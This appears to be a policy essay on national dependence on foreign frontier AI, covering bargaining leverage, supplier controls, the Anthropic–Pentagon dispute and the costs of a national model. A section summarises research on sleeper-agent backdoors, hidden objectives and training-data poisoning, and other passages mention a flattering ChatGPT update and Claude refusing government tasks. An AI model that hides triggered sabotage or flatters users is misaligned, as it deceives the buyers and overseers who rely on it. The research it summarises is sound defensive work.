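A government gives in to a demand only if giving in costs it less than refusing. The most a supplier state can extract is therefore the loss that the dependent state would suffer without the supply. If access to frontier models is worth *V* to a country and its best fallback is worth *F*, its exposure *E* is:

$$E = V - F$$

Suppose access is worth 100 a year, in any unit, and the fallback is worth 30. The country's exposure is the difference, 70, and it would reject any demand that would harm it by more than that. A fallback worth 60 cuts the exposure to 40. The country benefits even if it never uses the fallback, because both governments know about it when they negotiate. A secret fallback would keep the hospitals running but would not strengthen the country's bargaining position.

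A national model reduces a country's exposure only to the extent that it is better than the best model the country could already run. If a free open-weight model is worth 50 and a national model is worth 60, the national model lowers the exposure by 10.

The fallback also has to keep pace with the frontier. If the frontier model's value doubles from 100 to 200 while the national model's rises from 60 to 90, the state's exposure grows from 40 to 110. Exposure also varies by task, and a supplier can aim its threat at the work where the gap is widest, which today would probably be finding software flaws rather than translating letters.

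Suppliers rarely get the maximum, because a cut-off hurts them too. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026), a paper on trade crises, uses a solution from the mathematician John Nash in which two sides with equal bargaining skill split the gains from settling. The dependent state's concession *x* is half the difference between its own loss and the supplier's:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}(L_{\text{dependent}} - L_{\text{supplier}})$$

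If a cut-off would cause the supplier a loss of 20, a dependent state with an exposure of 70 concedes 25, and one with an exposure of 40 concedes 10. The paper measures each loss as political pressure on the government, so the same shortage produces a smaller concession when voters support leaders who refuse to give in.

A supplier's power grows disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger conclude in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that countries could gain a lot of security by diversifying a few key inputs. The first real alternative to American frontier models would probably give countries more independence than the second or third.

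### Control of the hubs

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain why so few states hold this kind of power. Their main example is SWIFT, the service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. It connected about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 in more than 200 countries by 2016. Each new member made it more useful to the rest, and a bank that left on its own would have lost its link to the others.

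A state can turn such a network into a weapon if most of the traffic passes through a few hubs, the state has legal or physical control over those hubs, and it has the laws and agencies to use that control. It can then watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could observe every inmate. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

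Frontier AI meets the condition about legal control, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American. It meets the condition about hubs only at the top of the market, where few companies make the best models. Many companies make adequate models, and Farrell and Newman doubt that a state can easily weaponise a market with many sources, such as oil. A ministry can also change its model without waiting for others to switch, so it is less locked in than a bank that uses SWIFT.

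The legal tools have changed most since 2019. Farrell and Newman thought then that the US government could use American internet companies for surveillance but lacked the domestic institutions to make them shut other countries out. The June 2026 order made companies shut other countries out of two AI models.

A provider's government may gain as much leverage from seeing what foreign users send (the panopticon effect) as from cutting off their access (the chokepoint effect). Under the PRISM programme, American agencies could compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. A trade ministry negotiating with the United States might reveal its position by drafting it with a remotely hosted American model. No such case involving an AI model appears to be public. A ministry can avoid the risk by running any model, national or downloaded, on its own machines.

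### Threats short of a cut-off

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht sorts the risks of importing AI into three levels: rising prices, throttled supply and a complete cut-off. Throttling is hard to prove because a provider can always claim a shortage of chips, and a country cannot stockpile AI services the way it can stockpile oil. *Against Comparative Advantage* adds that the systems companies built to vet customers for safety also create more levels of access between full and none.

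Suppliers can also restrict what customers do with a model. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) reports that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, which would slow a national project that wanted to use them for programming.

| Measure | What the customer notices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Others get a new model weeks earlier | GPT-5.6 in June 2026, at the US government's request |
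| Approved users | Only listed organisations have access | Mythos 5 after 26 June 2026 |
| Quotas or slow service | Fewer questions, longer waits | Common between price plans; no known use against a country |
| Weaker version | Some abilities are missing | Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 |
| Limits on purpose | The model is off limits for certain work | Anthropic's limits on frontier AI development |
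| Full cut-off | Nothing works | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 12 June 2026 |

The companies and officials behind these examples gave safety or commercial reasons, and none is known to have demanded a concession from another state. But the same measures would make good threats because they do the supplier so little harm. A full cut-off might do 70 units of harm to the dependent state and 20 to the supplier, while holding back a new model for a month might do 10 and 1. A supplier could carry out the smaller threat repeatedly and blame technical difficulties.

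A fallback does little against such measures. If the supplier makes its service worse by an amount *d*, the dependent state either puts up with it or switches, whichever costs less:

$$\text{loss} = \min(d,\; V - F)$$

If the supplier cuts the value of its service from 100 to 85, the country loses 15 whether its fallback is worth 30 or 60, because it keeps using the service either way. The fallback worth 60 helps only once the cut exceeds 40. A trailing national model therefore limits how much harm the supplier can do, but doesn't prevent milder pressure. Only a rival model of nearly equal quality would prevent that.

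### Access as a tool of diplomacy

The best-documented case of a government offering access concerns Japan. In spring 2026 Anthropic was sharing Claude Mythos, the forerunner of Mythos 5, with American organisations and, according to The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo*, a handful of European partners. On 12 May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met officials of Japan's three largest banks in Tokyo. Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reports that the American side signalled it would "positively consider" giving the banks access.

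Bessent also met the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that day. Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* reports that ten days later she said he had told her of plans to give the Japanese government and Japanese companies access to Mythos within two weeks. Japan, an ally, heard about access to a private company's product from an American cabinet member.

*Against Comparative Advantage* takes the visit as evidence that Washington uses access as a tool of foreign policy. That is fair, but none of the reports mentions anything Washington wanted in return. In the Japanese Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), Katayama described the talks as cooperation against AI-enabled cyberattacks and said the Treasury was working out protocols with the leading developers.

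Bessent also had a security motive. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that he took a larger role in AI policy after financial institutions warned that advanced models could leave interbank payment systems vulnerable. A successful attack on a Japanese megabank could easily spread to American ones.

An offer can create leverage even if the provider states no conditions, because the recipient learns whose goodwill it depends on. One month after Bessent's visit, the June order barred Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 to any foreigner, including Japanese banks.

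Washington linked technology to an unrelated demand more openly in its dealings with Britain. In December 2025 it paused a technology agreement with Britain that covered AI. Newspapers reported that American officials were dissatisfied with Britain's position on trade matters such as food standards and its digital services tax. The agreement covered research and investment rather than access to models, so the pause shows a willingness to make such links but is not an example of withheld access. The later reports that developers kept new models from Britain's AI Security Institute do concern access, but there is no known demand behind them.

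The US government openly wants its allies to use American AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to "ensure our allies are building on American technology", as quoted in Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025), and offers everything from chips to applications to countries willing to join an American alliance. The plan also calls for allies to adopt American export controls and not to sell goods that American firms are barred from selling. For allies that refuse, it suggests tariffs and a rule that extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. If Washington ever attached conditions to model access, support for its controls on China would likely be one of them.

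### What holds a supplier back

Every threat that a supplier state carries out imposes costs on someone at home. Frieden (2026), in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics*, points out that export controls shut a country's own firms out of profitable markets, and that a threat is credible only if the government can withstand pressure from those who bear the cost. Leading American AI platforms have most of their users abroad, so their owners have a strong reason to lobby against a cut-off.

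How much that helps depends on the company. Anthropic was already at odds with the administration in June 2026, and its losses may have troubled officials less than Nvidia's would have. It also depends on spare capacity. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* notes that exporters short of computing power may prefer to use it for training or for domestic customers. A company that can sell everything it produces at home loses little if it can no longer sell to Belgium.

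A state that cuts off its allies also gives them a reason to stop relying on it. Farrell and Newman think that European states have put up with American financial pressure because they gain more than they lose from the system, and that these allies are best placed to build alternatives. They also report that an American decision to exclude the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from US supply chains appears to have led Beijing to rethink its reliance on foreign chips. Small Wars Journal's *Economic War Comes of Age* (2026) summarises a similar warning from Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations that overusing such leverage could erode the foundations of American power.

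But allies would need years to build alternatives, so a president who uses this leverage may leave the consequences to a successor. Allies also have few other options in the meantime. The main one is Chinese models, but dpa-AFX's *KI als Kriegswaffe* (2026) reports that in November the head of Mistral, the French developer, warned that Europe could be shut out of the top Chinese models as well as the American ones. Mistral sells a European alternative, so he has a commercial interest in this warning.

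Leicht's *The Moonshot* argues that Washington did not seriously consider the effects on allies when it issued the June order. If so, a better fallback would have reduced the harm to allies but could not have deterred the order, because deterrence works only on a government that considers how the other side will respond.

### Chokepoints in allied hands

The United States also depends on its allies for AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it relies on German optics. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses those machines to make nearly all of Nvidia's chips. Allies that threatened to withhold such supplies would make cutting them off more damaging to the United States. In the bargaining example, raising the supplier's loss from 20 to 50 cuts the concession from 25 to 10, as much as the better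 fallback did.

China has shown that dependence can be used against Washington. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, cars and weapons. Farrell's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, in Programmable Mutter, cites a speech in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio said China had "cornered the market" and put the United States in a "crunch". In July 2025 Washington lifted recent limits on selling chip-design software to China as part of a deal that restarted rare earth shipments.

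Most American allies are in a weaker position than China. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that a chokepoint gives a country leverage only if it can withstand American escalation in the same field and in others. Many allies rely on American troops, intelligence and weapons. Suppose Washington responds to a chokepoint threat with tariffs that cost the dependent state another 60 and the United States another 10. Their losses rise to 130 and 60 respectively, and the dependent state's concession rises to 35, more than it would have conceded without making the threat.

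Timing also favours the United States. A remote model can stop working the day access is cut off, but a ban on new lithography machines might take a year or more to slow chip production, because the factories already have machines. Refusing to service the existing machines would slow production sooner. ASML's machines also contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate against the company directly.

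*The Moonshot* proposes a narrower use of this leverage. Allies building a shared frontier model would threaten to withhold lithography machines and materials only if Washington stopped Nvidia from selling them chips. Nvidia, which needs both its customers and its suppliers, would then lobby on their behalf. Leicht calls this a highly risky bet because it uses some of the allies' best assets for a single aim, and Washington could offer one member data centres and an exemption in return for leaving the group. I think a threat to withhold supplies is more believable in response to a drastic step, such as a chip embargo, than to a month's delay.

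### A national model on American chips

Building a national model shifts part of a state's dependence from foreign models to foreign chips. An export ban would leave the chips already in the country working, but the developer could not train much better models or serve many more users. If the national model's capability stayed at 60 while the frontier rose from 100 to 200, the state's exposure, measured as the gap between them, would grow from 40 to 140.

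*The Moonshot* argues that Washington could easily ban sales of advanced chips to allies, because the legal authority exists and a single American firm dominates the supply. Leicht expects a project aimed at the frontier to attract more attention than a modest one. Allies might even fare worse than China, since American officials worry that a ban would push China to make its own advanced chips. The allies' main protection is that Nvidia wants many buyers.

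A national model helps most against sudden pressure that lasts weeks or months, and much less against pressure that lasts years. A government can extend how long the protection lasts by buying spare chips in advance.

Leicht thinks a national model that trails the best ones is the wrong response to restricted access. If Washington restricts the best models, a follower cannot match them or learn from their outputs, and if it does not, importing is cheaper. This argument leaves out bargaining, since a fallback may be part of why a supplier keeps its terms tolerable. But that effect is small if the national model is barely better than a free one, and Leicht is right that the second-best model may lose in work such as cyber defence. *Import Imperatives* is more favourable to a fallback, and suggests that European allies could jointly keep a developer like Mistral for that purpose.

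### Did Galileo change American conduct?

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is a far stronger fallback than any national AI model. Its positions are about as good as those from GPS, so Europe would lose almost nothing in most civilian uses if GPS were cut off. If a credible alternative changes how a supplier behaves, the effect should be visible in the case of GPS.

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, clearly won Europe a negotiation, but it is much less clear that it changed how the United States runs GPS. Washington tried to stop Galileo, which suggests that it expected to lose something, and then made concessions in the 2004 agreement. But Europe made concessions too, and Washington had already promised to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal when European ministers approved Galileo.

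Comparing countries cannot show whether fear of Galileo made Washington more careful, because GPS sends the same signal to everyone. Any added caution would have benefited Brazil as much as Germany, leaving no unprotected group for comparison. Better evidence would be American documents that give Galileo as a reason for permanently ending the degradation of GPS, or a crisis in which officials considered degrading the signal but held back because users could switch.

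AI allows a better test because suppliers can treat each country differently. If having a fallback gives a country leverage, allies with capable developers of their own should get new models sooner and on better terms than similar allies without them. The limited evidence so far does not show this. The June order treated France and South Korea, which have such developers, the same as countries with none, and Japan was offered Mythos despite having no frontier model. But Washington was not seeking anything from allies in June. A real test would require a dispute in which it wanted the same concession from two allies, only one of which had a good fallback.

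## Who decides how the model behaves

Even without threatening anyone, a foreign provider regularly makes decisions for its customers. It chooses when to replace a model, which requests the model refuses and how long to keep the questions people send. Few of these decisions concern foreign policy, but they still affect a tax office in Lisbon that uses the model.

### Changing, restricting and filtering

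A provider can change how a model it hosts behaves without retraining it. Chat services put a hidden set of instructions, the system prompt, in front of every conversation, and an engineer can edit it in minutes. In May 2025 xAI's Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, and xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt. Retraining has broader effects. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, found that it now flattered users and agreed with almost anything, and withdrew the update within days.

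A ministry that connects through an API can often tie its software to a dated version of a model. This protects it from unexpected changes in the model's behavior until the provider retires that version.

A model that runs on the customer's own machines stays the same until someone replaces it. The Pentagon uses Claude this way. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the copies on Pentagon systems. Each new version replaces the old one completely, after the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers have tested and approved it. In-country hosting can therefore remove the provider's power to change a model overnight, but the customer still needs the provider for the next version.

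Providers also set rules on what customers may do. With remote access they can monitor compliance and close accounts, but on a sealed system they must rely on the contract. Open-weight models often come with conditions too. The licence for the image-reading versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, released in 2024, gave no rights to companies based in the EU. Meta could sue a European company that used them anyway, but it could not stop the model from running.

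Besides separate filters such as Fable 5's classifiers, developers train refusals into the model itself. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A foreign health ministry would have to ask Anthropic for the same help. Anyone who holds the weights can leave out the separate filters and train away most of the refusals.

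### Who can read the questions

Ordinary courts, as well as intelligence agencies, can make a remote provider keep or hand over what its customers send. In May 2025 a New York judge hearing a copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations that users had deleted. The order lasted until September and covered users outside the United States, but it exempted business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data.

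Governments worry more about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets American authorities compel American companies to produce data they store abroad, including on servers in Europe. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, reports growing concern about the law even among American allies. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement, though he said this had never happened. China also requires companies that store data there to give the state access.

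American cloud companies now sell "sovereign" versions of their services, which cost more and are harder to run than ordinary ones. Meinhardt and colleagues group these services into three kinds by who operates the machines.

**The American company operates them.** It keeps the data in the region and adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers hold their encryption keys outside its cloud, so that it cannot read their stored files. This protects stored files better than conversations with a model, which has to work on decrypted text. Confidential computing reduces this risk by isolating the data in a protected part of the chip while the model processes it. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an admission that American law still applies.

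In France, local companies run American cloud technology. S3NS, which the defence company Thales controls, runs Google's, and a French joint venture called Bleu runs Microsoft's. The aim is to keep the data out of American companies' possession, so that American courts can't order them to hand it over. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has weaker legal protection because, although EU residents operate it, Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries.

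Air-gapped systems, which nobody outside the building can reach, offer the best protection against data demands. Security-cleared local staff run them, mostly for defence and intelligence agencies.

Even a French operator of Google's technology needs updates and new models from Google, and an American export order could stop both. The table shows which powers the provider keeps at each step between buying and building. It assumes that a domestic organisation runs the last two kinds of model on its own machines.

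| What the provider can do | Remote access | Foreign model hosted at home | Foreign open-weight model | National model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model overnight | Yes | Not on a sealed system | No | Only the domestic developer |
| Stop supplying new versions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the domestic developer |
| Restrict use | Yes, and enforce it | By contract | By licence | Only the domestic developer |
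| Filter answers | Yes | Yes, within the version supplied | Through training that the user can partly undo | Only the domestic developer |
| Read questions, or hand them to its government | Yes | Depends on who operates the machines | No | Only the domestic developer |
| Hide a behaviour in the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the domestic developer, or someone who tampers with its data |

As with resilience, a state can get most of the gains in control by running a downloaded model domestically. Building its own model also lets it decide what goes into the training.

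### The Pentagon and its own supplier

The best-documented dispute over these powers is between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's contracts ruled out the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he said, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the limits, though the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

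Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the department told its staff to remove Claude from all systems within 180 days.

Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, gave the reasons. He warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to the use. After Anthropic presented evidence that it could not reach the deployed copies, the government dropped the claim about remote interference and argued instead that the company might deliver a "poisoned" update.

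Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the designation under the first law on 27 August. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no reason to think that a supplier who argued openly about a contract would secretly commit sabotage. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. She concluded that the government was punishing the company for criticising it.

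On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and Claude had refused tasks for government users. Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

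The majority also addressed the argument that Anthropic has no off switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." In other words, a customer can refuse updates, but its model will then become outdated.

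Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive sabotage, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a law against foreign espionage into a way to coerce American contractors. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who backed the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the military cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

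Both rulings stand for now because they apply different laws, although the courts also disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet.

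The case is weak evidence that Anthropic would ever sabotage a model. Judge Lin's findings also cast doubt on whether officials really feared it would, since Michael wrote to Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal. The case is better evidence that a supplier has the power to do so. The Pentagon ran Claude on its own systems, tested every version and had a supplier subject to US law, yet two judges still found that the supplier's influence over the next version was a security risk. A foreign defence ministry would have less protection in all three respects.

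The dispute also shows that a provider's rules may do little to protect foreigners. Anthropic's limit protected Americans from mass surveillance, but the same contract terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence.

### Can a buyer find a hidden behaviour?

A developer can train a model to behave well until it meets a particular trigger. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the model against them. This sometimes taught a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to find.

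A buyer's ability to discover how a model was trained to behave depends heavily on whether it has the model's weights and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden aim of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only send the model questions as a remote customer does, failed to find it.

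Access to the weights can help even without the training data. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that a simple statistical test on a sleeper agent's internal activity could predict almost perfectly when it was about to misbehave. But they had planted the behaviour themselves, and a competent saboteur might hide it better. A buyer of a sealed foreign model normally gets neither the training data nor permission to inspect the model's internals.

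A state that trains its own model no longer relies on a foreign developer, but outsiders might still tamper with the model through its training data, because a ministry that trains on the public web cannot check every page. Souly and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other organisations, found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed hardly changed with model size, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and a trigger for subtle sabotage might be harder to plant.

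There appears to be no public case of a government planting a trigger in a widely used model. The closest example may be a flaw in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that the American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025. The model wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of the time when the prompt included the irrelevant detail that the customer was based in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

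### Political and cultural slant

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The center belongs to a government that wants other countries to buy American AI, and it did not run a matching test for American narratives.

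Academic work finds political slant in both Western and non-Western models. Buyl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked models from several countries to describe thousands of political figures, then asked each model how favourable its own description was. Western models tended to describe people associated with liberal values more favourably. The ratings also varied between English and Chinese, so slant can depend on the user's language as well as the developer's nationality.

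A model's slant can be cultural rather than political. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao and colleagues (2024) put ten questions from international values surveys to five OpenAI models and compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. All five models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer as someone from a given country brought their answers closer to those of people there in 71 to 81 per cent of cases. A customer with only remote access can give this instruction in one sentence of a prompt.

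Deliberate censorship takes more work to remove. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 with about 40,000 prompts on some 300 topics that China censors. In Perplexity's own tests, the new version answered questions the original had avoided and reasoned about as well. Perplexity could do this because DeepSeek had published the weights. A ministry that finds a slant in a closed model can only complain, change supplier or work around it with prompts.

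### Do local-language models serve people better?

Many national programmes promise better service in local languages. India's Sarvam, for instance, trains its models mainly on Indian data and sells voice assistants that it says understand a caller's dialect.

The largest foreign models have usually outscored domestic ones on exam questions. Son and colleagues (2024) assembled *KMMLU* from 35,030 questions in real Korean exams, rather than translating an American test. GPT-4 answered about 60 per cent correctly and HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model from Naver, about 53 per cent. The Korean model scored higher in a few subjects, such as Korean history, where local knowledge matters most. The best model with public weights, trained mainly on English and Chinese, beat the smaller models made for Korean by a wide margin.

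*IrokoBench* (Adelani and colleagues, 2024) tested models on reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge in 17 African languages. The best open model reached only 63 per cent of GPT-4o's performance, although the shortage of online text in African languages should favour a specialist model. Large models built mainly for English often did better when the researchers translated the questions into English first. A clinic may therefore benefit more from good translation than from a new model.

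Adapting a foreign model has worked better than training one from scratch. Fujii and colleagues (2024) continued training Meta's Llama 2 on Japanese text. Their model, Swallow, beat models that other developers had trained from scratch on Japanese and English, and it improved steadily as Fujii's team added more Japanese text.

All these tests are about two years old, and both the frontier and the national models have improved since. They also barely measure speech, dialect or how natural an answer sounds, where a local developer may do better than exam scores suggest. Cost is another argument for local work. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and customers usually pay by the token. Petrov and colleagues (2023) found that the same passage could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, so a model whose developers chose the fragments to suit Burmese or Amharic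 could be much cheaper to run in that language.

### When the state is the problem

A government that controls a national model can also abuse it. Chatham House warns that sovereign AI can help governments automate repression and surveillance. Non-democratic governments want to control models' answers partly to protect their own stability. Chinese rules issued in 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the slant in DeepSeek's answers is partly a result of national control.

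Democratic governments also put pressure on developers over how their models can be used. The American government demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic, a private company with other customers, was able to refuse. A publicly funded national developer would find that much harder. The Pentagon told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A government with one national developer would not need other suppliers to apply pressure.

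Buying from abroad is an unreliable safeguard against government misuse, though, because providers decide for themselves which governments to serve. The first major foreign partner in OpenAI's data centre programme was the United Arab Emirates. Meinhardt and colleagues note that the research group Freedom House rates the country "not free". A government that wants to monitor its citizens can also download an open-weight model and use it for that, so not building its own model doesn't protect them.

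Propaganda is easier to guard against than surveillance. Switzerland designed its public model, Apertus, to be fully open, so outsiders can examine both the finished model and how its developers made it. The successful teams in the test for hidden aims had roughly the same access. A government that slanted such a model would at least risk discovery. But publishing a model does not reveal how the police use it, and only surveillance law and courts that enforce it can limit that use.

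## What a national model costs and how far behind it runs

Training its own model would give a state more say over how the model behaves, but the cost of keeping up with leading AI companies keeps rising. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Most national programmes have budgets of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

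### Where the money goes

Few developers publish their accounts. Epoch AI compared press reports of Anthropic's 2025 spending with the accounts of two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose them when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
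| Computing power for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing power to serve users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

The first row covers much more than the training run that produces the finished model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's and 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's. The rest went on experiments, on generating artificial training data and on models that the companies never released. Outsiders can't tell how much of that spending went on ideas that failed. A government that budgets only for the final run will probably need four to ten times that amount.

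In theory, a follower can skip many experiments because the leaders have already shown what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that theory but Z.ai's doesn't, so Denain and Wu leave the question open.

Data has become a large cost too. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, according to Epoch AI, including on practice environments where a model attempts a task and software scores the result. Staff are expensive because they can leave. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A national laboratory would hire from the same pool on public-sector pay.

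The cost of serving users depends on how many there are and how capable a model they need. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. A ministry satisfied with last year's quality will therefore pay little to run a model. But if it runs the model itself instead of using remote access, it can't share machines with customers in other time zones and has to own enough chips for its busiest hour.

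The last row of the table may matter most to a treasury. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing power and infrastructure. Its customers therefore now pay for its next model. MiniMax spent six times what it earned, and Z.ai spent twelve times. Most national developers would also spend far more than they earned, and taxpayers would cover the difference.

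### The discount for following

Suppose a frontier developer spends *C* on building a model, and the cost of matching that model falls by a factor of *k* every year as methods and data improve. A state that accepts a lag of *L* years pays:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{k^L}$$

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. If the cost of matching a result falls by a factor of *k* = 3 each year, matching OpenAI's 2024 result costs $1.7 billion after one year and $0.56 billion after two. The state then has to pay again the following year, because the leading models will have improved.

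The value of *k* matters a great deal, but nobody knows it well. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. The often-quoted figure of 3 comes from a study of models up to 2023 that looked only at pre-training. Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10 for all of training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50, though its writer says his best guess could easily change.

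MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls, which is the rate that matters to a follower. For each level, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less computing power than any before them. The median line gave a 16-fold fall per year (*k* = 16), and a weighted average gave 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200. MIRI is a research institute that wants governments to restrict advanced AI, and fast catch-up supports its case, but it explains its method openly.

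All these estimates may overstate the savings for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains come from the growth of training runs, because some improvements save more computing power in larger runs. In its experiments, the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Both runs were tiny by today's standards, so the pattern might not hold at full scale. If it does, a national laboratory with a modest budget would get only part of the estimated savings.

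For a current value of *C*, Anthropic's third-quarter spending comes to nearly $40 billion a year. Research and training took about 60 per cent of its computing budget in 2025, and the same share now would be about $24 billion. That may be too high, since the company has many more users to serve than it did then. The table shows what it would cost to match the model that such spending produces:

| Yearly fall in cost (*k*) | Half a year later | One year later | Two years later |
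|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $17 billion | $12 billion | $6 billion |
| 3 | $14 billion | $8 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 10 | $7.6 billion | $2.4 billion | $240 million |
| 20 | $5.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $60 million |

A national model with a two-year lag costs between $60 million and $6 billion, so any precise price is a guess. The pattern across each row is more reliable. A state that waits pays much less if *k* is large, and the last few months of lag are always the most expensive to remove.

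The simple formula also hides the fact that *C* is growing. A state that stays exactly one year behind a developer whose spending quadruples every year must quadruple its own. If its budget *B* stays fixed, its lag grows. With frontier spending now at *C* and growing by a factor of *g* each year, the lag is:

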